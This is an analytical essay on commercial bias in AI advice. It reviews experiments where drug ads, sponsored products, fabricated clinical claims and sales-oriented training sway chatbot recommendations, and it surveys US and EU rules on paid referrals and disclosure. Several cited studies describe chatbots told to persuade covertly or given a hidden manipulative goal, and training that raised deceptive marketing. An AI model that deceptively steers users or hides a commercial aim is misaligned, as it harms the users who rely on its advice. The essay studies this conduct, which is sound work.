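A model's advice can shift even when nobody instructs it to favor anyone. Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai showed this with drug advertisements in a study that The Lancet Digital Health published in November 2026. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic recommended a treatment for each of 33 physician-written clinical cases. In some runs, a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement came immediately before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026).

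In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, the physician Jeannot (2026) describes a study that ran the same cases with and without an advertisement, so the difference in responses measures the advertisement's effect directly. The team collected 258,559 responses, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. In the main experiment, the model chose among four drugs, and the advertisement described one of them without asking the model to recommend it. In four combinations of model and case, the model never chose the advertised drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement. Two of these combinations involved dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug.

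The advertisement added more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's, but it had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. These were the versions available in February 2026, and newer ones have replaced them. The differences between companies suggest that developers can prevent the effect, but they don't show what Anthropic did differently.

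The advertisements shifted the models' choices among medically acceptable treatments but did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This makes the effect less dangerous for patients but harder to notice, since a doctor reviewing the answers one at a time would have approved of most of them. Many referrals are just as easy to defend. A doctor reading a transcript about a mild sore throat would seldom object to suggesting a visit, so a bias toward visits would appear only in comparisons across many cases.

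Jeannot also reports that when the models explained their choice freely, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers. The models' stated confidence did not change. Only 29.9% of the free-text answers mentioned the advertisement, so a user would often have read a sales argument as medical reasoning.

The test put the advertisement in the text given to the model. OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, and if the model never processes the ads, this result doesn't apply to ChatGPT. It is more relevant to a clinic's own chatbot. To book visits, the chatbot needs information about prices, services and available doctors, which might well come from the marketing department. The study didn't test whether such text increases referrals the way a drug advertisement made the model choose the drug more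 often. It also didn't cover specialized medical tools or patients' decisions.

Chatbots can also lead users to businesses through the web pages they link to. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that a team at the university asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. The chatbots gave 5,025 links in response to 540 queries, and 23.4% of the links led to businesses that sell treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Many of the stem cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating these conditions.

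Unlike the flight and drug tests, this study examined the sources that chatbots cite when answering ordinary health questions. It doesn't show that any clinic paid for a link or that any chatbot's operator earned from one. Clinics write a lot about stem cells because they sell them, and a chatbot that searches the web will find those pages. However, about 17% of the commercial links led to providers of applied behavior analysis, an autism therapy that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these providers published pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

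An experiment with skincare products helps explain why such pages might work. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash a choice between a well-known brand and invented ones with identical ratings and prices. The models almost always picked the known brand. When the researchers added fabricated claims of clinical evidence to an invented brand's description, the models picked that brand 73% of the time. Warnings about limited stock raised its share to only about 12%.

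Crude sales pressure swayed these models far less than something that resembled a medical trial did. The Simon Fraser University team notes that stem cell clinics use the language of research to look legitimate. With Claude Sonnet, the invented brand's share eventually fell from 55% to 9% when the claims became more aggressive. The advantage also faded when every invented brand made similar claims, because the models then mostly returned to the known brand.

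### Training a model to sell

All these experiments changed the text that a model reads. A company can also change the model itself through training, for example by rewarding answers that lead to sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models for competitive success in simulated markets, elections and social media. As sales rose by 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In the simulated elections, disinformation rose by 22.3% as vote share rose by 4.9%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of a model's sales pitches were deceptive before, a 14% rise would bring the share to 11.4%.

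The absolute effect may therefore be modest, but its source is worrying. El and Zou rewarded models for success with an audience, and deception emerged as a by-product, even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. In the flight test, Wu and colleagues detected no false factual claims from models that had only a commercial instruction. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, since a sales pitch leaves more room for invention than a list of fares does. Still, training for sales may produce a kind of bias that a written instruction alone does not.

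El and Zou's results from actual language models lend some support to the theoretical prediction about training on paid bookings alone, although their audiences were simulated and their products weren't medical or legal advice. The simulated customers also had no real symptoms, such as a sore throat, that could turn out to be harmless. An operator that trained a model on paid bookings alone could publish the model's full instructions, and they might contain only requests to be honest.

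### No test with a paid consultation

None of these experiments gave the operator an interest in selling a consultation with a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. The homework test had a paid service but no uncertainty about whether the user needed it. The payday loan test involved financial advice, but the paid product was a loan. Omar and colleagues used medical cases, but their advertisers sold drugs, and every answer in the main experiment was a choice of treatment rather than a decision about whether to see a doctor.

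*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, randomly gave patients access to a chatbot before outpatient visits. It also compared models under two instructions, which presented the model as either a pre-visit assistant or a direct medical consultant. A test of commercial bias would have to vary who earns from the model's advice, but these instructions vary the model's role.

Economists have also started to study language models in markets for credence goods. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) adds generative AI to experiments on these markets, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines language models in markets where one side knows more than the other. In the usual laboratory version of such a market, the seller knows the buyer's problem for certain and the buyer doesn't.

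That design includes the buyer's ignorance, whereas in the flight test anyone can compare two fares. But an AI assessment of a sore throat can rely only on a probability, which the operator's income could also distort.

A medical version of the flight test would also need runs without the commercial instruction, which Wu and colleagues did not need. Hardly any assistant would recommend a flight at double the price unprompted, but the models that Hua and colleagues tested recommended unnecessary care in up to 64% of cases even with nothing to sell. If a model given a clinic's commercial instruction over-referred in 50% of cases, researchers could not tell how much the instruction contributed without testing the same model on the same patients without it. They would also need a third set of runs with a purely cautious instruction, because even a harmless-looking instruction raised unnecessary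 care in most of the models Hua and colleagues tested.

All the commercial interests in the experiments favored selling more, so the results don't cover operators that save money when users stay away. A company paid a fixed amount per patient (capitation) might tell its chatbot that doctors' time is scarce and that it should suggest home care where appropriate. If models followed that instruction as readily as many of them followed the one about airlines, illnesses would be missed.

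## Experiments on users: persuasion, disclosure and detection

The harm from biased advice depends on whether people follow it. In shopping experiments, people follow a persuasive model quite readily. But in the UK study by Bean and colleagues, people who consulted a chatbot about symptoms chose the right level of care no more often than people who didn't, so instructing a chatbot to promote paid services might not change their choices much either.

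### Choosing a free book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book to receive after the study. The catalog had 5,495 Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40. A program randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

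The first experiment, in January 2026, had three groups. One used a search engine that put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. Another used a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its original catalog description. The third used the same chatbot, instructed to persuade people to take the sponsored books.

The second experiment, in February, added two groups that both used the persuading chatbot. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. For the other group, the researchers told the model to hide its aim.

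After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. They also reported whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed nothing scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of $1 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 33.1% | 2.9% |
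| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30.3% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its aim | 40.7% | 38.2% | 9.5% |

Position alone made little difference, but the rate more than doubled when the models were instructed to persuade. The results were similar for all five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Wu and colleagues found much larger differences between models, perhaps because they only suggested that the models favor a sponsor.

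The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and the comparison group, which saw no labels, came from the earlier experiment. Labels may help somewhat, but even a 15-point reduction would have left the rate far above the 26.8% for neutral descriptions.

The version that concealed its aim steered fewer people to the promoted books than the open version did, partly because the model treated the other books more evenly. It still steered far more people than search did, and fewer than one in ten people could identify the promoted books.

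The detection scores probably understate what people knew. The group shown labels scored only 35.1%, so many people may not have regarded a labeled product as a sign of bias. Without labels, 22.3% of people in the persuasion group reported any bias, and those who did were usually right about which books the model had favored.

### Why a book is a weak stand-in for a doctor's visit

Everyone in the experiment was going to choose a book, so the model could influence only which one, whereas a person with a sore throat has to decide whether to see a doctor at all. The $1 offer comes closer to that decision because people had to turn down money to keep their book. Persuasion had no clear effect on that choice: people who had talked to the persuading chatbot kept their book 7.4 percentage points more often than those who read neutral descriptions, with an uncertainty range of about −2 to +17 points.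 A seven-point rise in bookings would matter a great deal to a clinic, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

The book was also free, and because the sponsorships were random, a sponsored book was as likely to suit the reader as any other. People therefore lost almost nothing by following the model's advice. That may also be why the labels had so little effect, since people had little reason to avoid a book just because it was sponsored.

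The $39 price of a visit should make people more careful. But patients can't judge whether they need a doctor the way readers can judge which books they like, and they may be frightened. The effect on medical visits could be smaller or larger than the effect on books, so the 61.2% figure can't be used to estimate how many people would book a visit.

### Labels that people miss or disregard

An earlier study, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), put the advertising inside the chatbot's answers. The 179 participants worked on everyday tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used one that worked products into its answers, and 58 used the advertising version with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an ad. About half of those 58 didn't notice the link, and at most four clicked it.

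Tang and colleagues found that, without the link, people rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained ads. Some participants thought the advertisers' links were references. The groups had only about 30 people each, the models are now old, and the study measured opinions rather than purchases.

Roughly 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A patient who wonders why a free assessment suggests a visit could ask it the same question. A truthful answer in the chat would probably reach more people than a link.

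In an Ipsos poll, 63% of US adults said ads would reduce their trust in AI search results (Search Engine Journal, *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*). *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an ad for a product that users had asked about could lower their trust, because the AI seemed less neutral.

Lowering users' trust in a chatbot doesn't necessarily make them less likely to follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tends to agree with its users. A plain notice that it was an AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. Explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

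### Disclosures that reduced persuasion

People were persuaded less when they were told exactly what the chatbot was trying to do than when they saw only an AI label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a model that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants given no notice and by 13.1 points among those shown a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those shown the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

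People learned nothing new from the plain label, since at least 98% of every group knew that they were talking to an AI. The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen, so it couldn't adjust its arguments to the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the instructions together, so they can't tell which part made the difference. They also measured political views, which people can change without spending money.

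In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) flagged manipulation during the conversation. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. From the third reply on, about half of the participants saw tags on manipulative messages and could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive. The beliefs of those who saw tags moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't.

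The tags lowered people's ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Even with the tags on screen, 40.5% of users' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

This kind of protection would be hard to provide in a real service. Smith and colleagues took the tags from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When they tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model barely agreed with them. An outside company therefore could not use this method to sell a reliable warning system for other companies' chatbots.

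The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether tags would lead people to reject good advice. That would be a serious problem in medicine, where the people in Bean and colleagues' study already tended to choose too little care.

Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Both chatbot experiments fit that description rather well, which is a reason to doubt their successes. A clinic would be more likely to disclose that it earns money when patients book visits, which is true and much less alarming than an order to conceal a goal. If A/B tests had gradually shaped the clinic's wording, there might be no such order to disclose.

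### When human advisers disclose a conflict

Older research on human advisers is more discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers examined a jar of coins closely, then advised people who had a much poorer view of the jar and had to estimate its value. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. People who knew about this conflict still didn't discount the advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed it.

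Suppose an adviser with a conflict of interest is helping a client estimate the money in a jar that holds $20. If the adviser hides the conflict and says $24, the client believes it and guesses $4 too high. If the adviser discloses the conflict and says $28, the client takes off $2 and guesses $6 too high, a worse estimate despite knowing about the conflict.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two reasons advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They expect clients to discount their advice, so they inflate it in advance, and they feel that warning clients gives them moral permission to exaggerate. A language model presumably feels no such permission, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment the models promoted books in nearly the same way with and without labels. They occasionally presented a book's sponsorship as a sign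 of its quality.

The first reason could still apply to an operator. If a disclosure lowers bookings, the next A/B test will favor whatever wording restores them, even if nobody intends to cancel out the disclosure. A study that keeps the chatbot the same, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, can't detect this effect.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would cost the adviser money. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), which drew partly on medical scenarios, added that clients who have just heard about a conflict of interest may fear that turning down the advice will look like an accusation.

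Some people trust an adviser more after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest. In the experiments in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018), readers sometimes thought a blogger more expert after a disclosure, though less so when they stopped to think about it. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016), prostate cancer patients were more likely to have surgery if their surgeon had disclosed a bias toward surgery.

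Cain and Banker note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may weaken these effects outside the laboratory. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

In the 2013 experiments, the pressure to comply weakened when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser didn't know the client had been told, when the client could decide in private, or when the client could change their mind later. A chatbot user has privacy and can close the window without offending anyone, so the pressure should be weaker with software than with a surgeon. It could return once the user is on a video call with a doctor who earns from the treatment.

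### Two truthful wordings of one result

In Salvi and colleagues' transcripts, the models praised sponsored books almost every time, so praise couldn't explain why people chose them in some conversations and not in others. The best predictor was how the models treated the alternatives. When a model added caveats about all the other books and none about the sponsored ones, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated all the books equally. Flat, brief descriptions of the alternatives were associated with an increase of about 19 points, and linking the sponsored books to the reader's tastes with about 12. These are only associations because the models chose their own tactics, and people who were easy to persuade may have led the models to use these tactics more.

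For a free assessment, the alternative to a visit is resting at home. An operator could make a visit more attractive by giving rest a brief mention at the end, without exaggerating the illness. Take a sore throat with an 8% chance of needing a prescription. One version of the result might read:

"Of 100 people with your symptoms, 92 recover with rest and fluids and eight need a prescription. See a doctor if your fever lasts more than three days. You can do that here by video for $39, today or later."

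The other might read:

"Of 100 people with your symptoms, eight need a prescription. You can see a doctor here by video for $39, today or later, and should do so if your fever lasts more than three days. The other 92 recover with rest and fluids."

Both versions contain the same facts. Suppose 10% of users book after the first version and 16% after the second (invented figures). Among 10,000 users, the second version leads to 600 more visits, and about 48 of those patients need a prescription. If, as in the earlier examples, a visit is worth $200 to a patient who needs a prescription and costs $50 to one who doesn't, users lose a net $18,000, while an operator with a $20 margin per visit gains $12,000.

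Suppose the operator adds a clear statement that it earns money from visits, and this halves the effect of the wording, as disclosing the instructions roughly did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. This prevents 300 of the extra visits and leaves users $9,000 better off. But if the symptoms had carried a 40% chance of needing treatment, 120 of those 300 people would have needed the visit, and the same disclosure would have left users $15,000 worse off.

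## Legal duties on the operator

US law can make it a crime for a clinic to pay a chatbot company $20 for each patient the company refers, but it generally allows the clinic to run the same chatbot itself and earn the same $20 from each visit. Most rules on paid referrals cover payments between separate parties, and the rules on the advice itself mainly prohibit false or misleading statements.

### Paying for a patient

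The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value for referring someone for a service that a federal health program may pay for, even in part. The text, in the Social Security Administration's *Criminal Penalties for Acts Involving Federal Health Care Programs*, also covers payments for recommending or arranging such a service. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Prosecutors used this statute against Practice Fusion over its pain alert.

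The statute doesn't apply when a patient pays $39 in cash for a visit and no federal program, such as Medicare or Medicaid, pays for anything that follows. It also exempts what an employer pays a genuine employee for providing covered care. Some states go further, such as California, which bars licensed health professionals from paying or accepting commissions for referrals, regardless of who pays for the care.

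Under the statute, a paid referral can be a crime whether or not the patient needed the service, but an unpaid referral is not a violation.

The closest official guidance for a chatbot that books appointments concerns online directories. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services tells companies, on request, whether it would penalize an arrangement. Its *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 23-04* (2023) considered a website that lets patients search for doctors for free and charges doctors for each new patient who books. The company's name is redacted, but the arrangement is much like Zocdoc's. OIG found that the fees would be illegal kickbacks if the company had the necessary intent, but that the risk of abuse was low enough not to impose penalties. It also counted free use of the site as something of value that might induce patients to buy care. A free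 AI assessment for Medicare patients would presumably count too.

OIG gave several reasons for its leniency. The company set its fees in advance and certified that they were fair market value. The fees didn't depend on the patient's insurance or affect the order of search results. The company told users that doctors paid. It also provided no care, had no affiliation with the listed doctors and didn't expressly recommend any of them. OIG contrasted this with "white coat" marketing, in which doctors promote services to people who trust them.

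That reasoning applies less well to a symptom chatbot. People usually come to a directory after deciding to see a doctor, whereas a chatbot helps them decide. A company that advised the visit and then collected the booking fee would be recommending care, even if it never praised a particular doctor. A chatbot run by a clinic would also be much closer to white coat marketing.

In its new opinion, HHS OIG relied on the company's own description of its business. After issuing an earlier opinion in 2019, it had learned that the real arrangement may have differed from what the company described then. OIG also identified a possible problem in the site's ranking algorithm, which uses more than 180 criteria and learns from users' clicks and bookings. Doctors can cap their monthly spending, and new patients can't book them once they reach the cap. If users therefore click on those doctors less, the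 algorithm could learn to rank them lower, which would amount to ranking them by what they are willing to pay. The company said it didn't know whether this would happen. OIG warned that it would contradict the company's promise not to rank doctors that way.

HHS OIG was stricter in June 2026, when it declined in *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 26-15* (2026) to approve an arrangement in which home care agencies pay a software company for the ability to accept hospital referrals electronically. Hospitals often choose the first agency to respond, so agencies that don't subscribe can lose almost every patient. OIG reasoned that patients might go to whoever paid instead of whoever gave the best care. It added that agencies might bill for unnecessary services to recover the cost, which is the same concern as over-referral.

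Referral services can get automatic protection from the statute only if they charge all participants uniformly, base the fee solely on their operating costs and don't vary it with the volume or value of federally funded referrals. A service that charged a fee for each booked patient would have trouble meeting those conditions. The 2026 opinion doesn't mention the 2023 one, so it is hard to predict how OIG would treat a chatbot that charged such a fee. OIG doesn't oppose referral services in general, since HHS OIG's *Browse Advisory Opinions* lists a favorable September 2026 opinion on a service that connects patients with hearing professionals.

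### Paying for a client

Lawyers follow state rules, which are mostly based on models from the American Bar Association (ABA). Under the ABA's Rule 7.2, a lawyer may pay for advertising but, with narrow exceptions, not for a recommendation. The ABA kept this ban when it revised its advertising rules in 2018, according to the Connecticut Bar Association (2018).

A comment on the rule allows lawyers to buy leads, with conditions. Under the version in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 7.2 Advertising* (2016), a lawyer must not pay a lead seller that appears to be recommending the lawyer, or that gives the impression it "has analyzed a person's legal problems" when choosing who gets the referral. A free AI assessment that reads a tenant's story and then names a suitable lawyer would give that impression. It could avoid the problem by sending the tenant to the next lawyer on a list, although this might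 leave the tenant worse off.

The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1294* (2026) applies such rules to an algorithm. Workers use a platform to log what happens to them on the job. The algorithm scores the entries and identifies possible claims, such as discrimination, but the workers never see the scores. Employment lawyers see the anonymized entries and scores, and use credits they have bought to request contact with a worker.

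The association's ethics committee allowed lawyers to pay for this if the platform doesn't recommend any lawyer, selects lawyers by neutral and disclosed criteria, and charges a price that doesn't depend on whether the worker hires the lawyer or on the lawyer's fee. The platform must also tell workers clearly, before they reveal anything confidential, that lawyers will see their entries, and a notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough.

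These conditions prevent the platform from sharing in the proceeds of a case, but it still earns more when lawyers ask to contact more workers. If each request cost $50 and a lower cutoff for flagging claims raised the number of requests from 1,000 to 1,500, the platform would earn another $25,000. The rules restrict how the platform matches a worker with a lawyer, but they barely address whether the worker needs one.

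The ABA's Rule 5.4 also bars lawyers from sharing their fees with nonlawyers. Most US jurisdictions follow it, according to the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers (APRL, 2024). An AI company therefore usually can't take 10% of what an injury lawyer earns from a client the company referred, which removes one reason to favor people with large claims. The company can still sell leads at a flat price, and it could charge more for the types of case that lawyers value most.

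States are moving in different directions. A few, such as Arizona, let nonlawyers own law firms. Since January 1, 2026, California has restricted its lawyers from sharing fees with such firms in other states. The restriction covers new contracts, according to the National Law Review's *New California Law Prohibits Fee Sharing with Alternative Business Structures* (2026). Holland & Knight (2025) note that its exceptions don't cover referral fees or purchased leads. In May 2026, the Washington, D.C., Court of Appeals asked for comments on a proposal to loosen the local rule, which lets lawyers share fees with nonlawyers only in firms whose "sole" purpose is legal services. The proposal would change "sole" to "principal", according to the D.C. Bar's *Comment on Proposed Amendments Regarding Fee Sharing and Nonlawyer Ownership* (2026).

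None of this affects a law firm that runs its own intake chatbot, because the firm pays nobody for the client.

### Whose interest the advice must serve

US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC interprets this duty as requiring advisers to give advice in the client's best interest, and to either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Robo-advisers have the same duty as human advisers. Stockbrokers have a similar but narrower obligation when they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer.

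This duty is much stronger than what a software company normally owes its users, but it protects clients, and someone who has linked their accounts to a free dashboard and is wondering whether to hire an adviser may not be one yet. At that stage the Act still prohibits fraud, and an adviser who pays an outside company for introductions must generally make sure that people learn about the payment. However, the full duty may begin only after the free assessment has influenced that person's decision to hire an adviser.

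In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered this earlier stage more directly. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), it was meant to stop brokers and advisers from using predictive technology, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investors. Firms would have had to look for conflicts in the software they used with investors, including prospective clients. If a conflict put the firm's interest first, they would have had to eliminate or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it.

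If a dashboard learned to suggest a call with an adviser mainly to people with large portfolios, the proposal would have required the firm to check whether the suggestions served those people or only its own revenue, and to change the software if they served only its revenue. This comes close to requiring the firm to set the referral threshold that serves the user.

The SEC argued that such software can spread a conflict to many investors at once, and that disclosure is a weak remedy when a complex system adjusts to each person. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Other critics said the technology was defined so broadly that it could include ordinary spreadsheets, and that existing duties already covered the problem.

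The critics were right that the scope was too broad, since firms would have had to check a lot of harmless software. Their second argument is weaker because the existing duties rely heavily on disclosure, which had mixed results in experiments.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC doesn't discuss the proposal's merits and says that any future action would start with a new proposal. The rule would have covered only brokers and investment advisers, not clinics, law firms or tax software.

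### What the user must be told

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices in nearly every field discussed here. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It judges the overall impression, so a literally true sentence can still break the law.

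The FTC alleged in 2022 that Credit Karma, which Intuit owns, had told people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards or had 90% odds of getting them, although for many offers almost a third of applicants were turned down. According to the FTC, the company knew from A/B tests that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than a more modest wording. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million. A free assessment would be open to the same objection if it told people they had a 30% chance of a tax error when the real figure was 10%.

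A low referral threshold is harder to challenge legally. If a clinic's chatbot correctly tells users that eight in a hundred people with a certain kind of sore throat need a prescription, and then suggests a visit, it has made no false claim. The clinic would be at more risk if it advertised the advice as independent or based purely on medical need, and its files showed that it had set the threshold to fill appointments. The SEC's case against Schwab relied on a similar mismatch between the stated reason for a recommendation and the real one.

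Whether failing to disclose a financial interest is deceptive depends partly on what people already expect. Most visitors to a clinic's website can guess that the clinic sells visits, but users of a general chatbot wouldn't guess that its operator received a fee for each booking, so omitting the fee is more likely to mislead them. The appeals court's March 2026 decision in the Intuit case affects where the FTC must prove such claims, but not the definition of deception.

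Utah's law on mental health chatbots took effect on May 7, 2025. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist and that people would reasonably believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars such a chatbot from advertising a specific product or service in a conversation unless it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or promotional agreement. The operator can't use what a person writes to choose what to advertise or how to present it. It also can't use those messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 13-72a-202* (2026) shows that the advertising section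 was still in the code in 2026.

These would be strong protections against biased referrals, but the section ends with an exemption for recommending help from a licensed professional, "including a specific licensed professional". If a user describes panic attacks, the operator can't use that description to choose an advertisement for a meditation app, but its chatbot can apparently use it to recommend a named therapist who works for the operator.

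Legislators presumably included the exemption because they didn't want chatbots to delay referring a suicidal person to a therapist. But it doesn't distinguish between therapists who pay the operator and those who don't. A regulator could argue that a paid recommendation is still an advertisement and needs a label. The operator could answer that the exemption covers the whole section, including the labeling rule, and the wording seems to favor the operator.

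Under a second exclusion, Utah Code doesn't count software as a mental health chatbot if it only analyzes what a person writes in order to connect them with a human therapist. A pure matching service is therefore exempt from the entire law, including its ban on selling users' health information, even if its operator sells leads. So operators with the most direct interest in referrals have the fewest duties under this law, though other privacy laws may still apply.

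### Proof that the assessment is accurate

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals, so a chatbot for patients doesn't qualify. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in its 2022 guidance on mobile apps that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. A chatbot that diagnoses an illness and proposes a treatment goes well beyond such a checklist.

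The maker's stated purpose affects how a product is regulated, so Amazon has a legal as well as a medical reason to say that Health AI isn't intended for diagnosis without a care provider's support. Sending people to a clinician for the final judgment can lower a company's regulatory burden, and it also brings in the clinician's fee.

The EU's written rules are stricter. Its Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must review the maker's evidence before sale. Some older products have until the end of 2028 to comply. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which let the makers of many symptom checkers place them in the lowest class and certify their own compliance. The UK regulator has said it plans to move more of this software into higher classes.

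None of these systems requires a regulator to examine how the operator earns money from the advice. The FDA asks about the financial interests of researchers who run clinical studies for a product's approval, but that concerns whether the evidence is reliable. A device maker can openly choose a low referral threshold and call it a safety margin. Its product will then miss few serious cases, which are reviewers' main concern.

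Reporting rules after a product goes on sale have a similar slant. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries, but usually not unneeded appointments.

Tax and legal assistants need no comparable approval before sale. Their makers mainly face questions about accuracy if they advertise it, as DoNotPay did when it compared its chatbot to a lawyer.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover,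 whichever is higher.

The Act's ban on manipulation covers a system's effects as well as its aims, so an operator whose wording became manipulative through A/B tests could still violate it even if nobody planned the harm. But an alarming description of a sore throat would rarely meet all the conditions, because the facts are correct, the user can still decline, and an unneeded visit costs little. The Act's preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

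The ban is more relevant to serious cases. If a chatbot deceived a frightened patient into paying for needless surgery, or pushed someone with debts into a ruinous loan, the harm could well be significant. A separate provision bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. For ordinary over-referral, the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices is probably more useful, because it prohibits misleading consumers about a purchase without requiring significant harm.

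### A free symptom chat with its own doctors

Suppose a US clinic offers a free symptom chat that refers people to doctors the clinic employs. A visit costs $39 in cash, and the clinic keeps $20 of it. With the figures used earlier, this margin lowers the referral threshold from 0.20 to 0.12. Now suppose a separate company runs the chat and an outside clinic pays it $20 per booking. The incentive and the referral threshold are the same as before, but the law treats the two arrangements differently.

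| Rule | Chat refers to the clinic's own doctors | Outside clinic pays the chat company |
|---|---|---|
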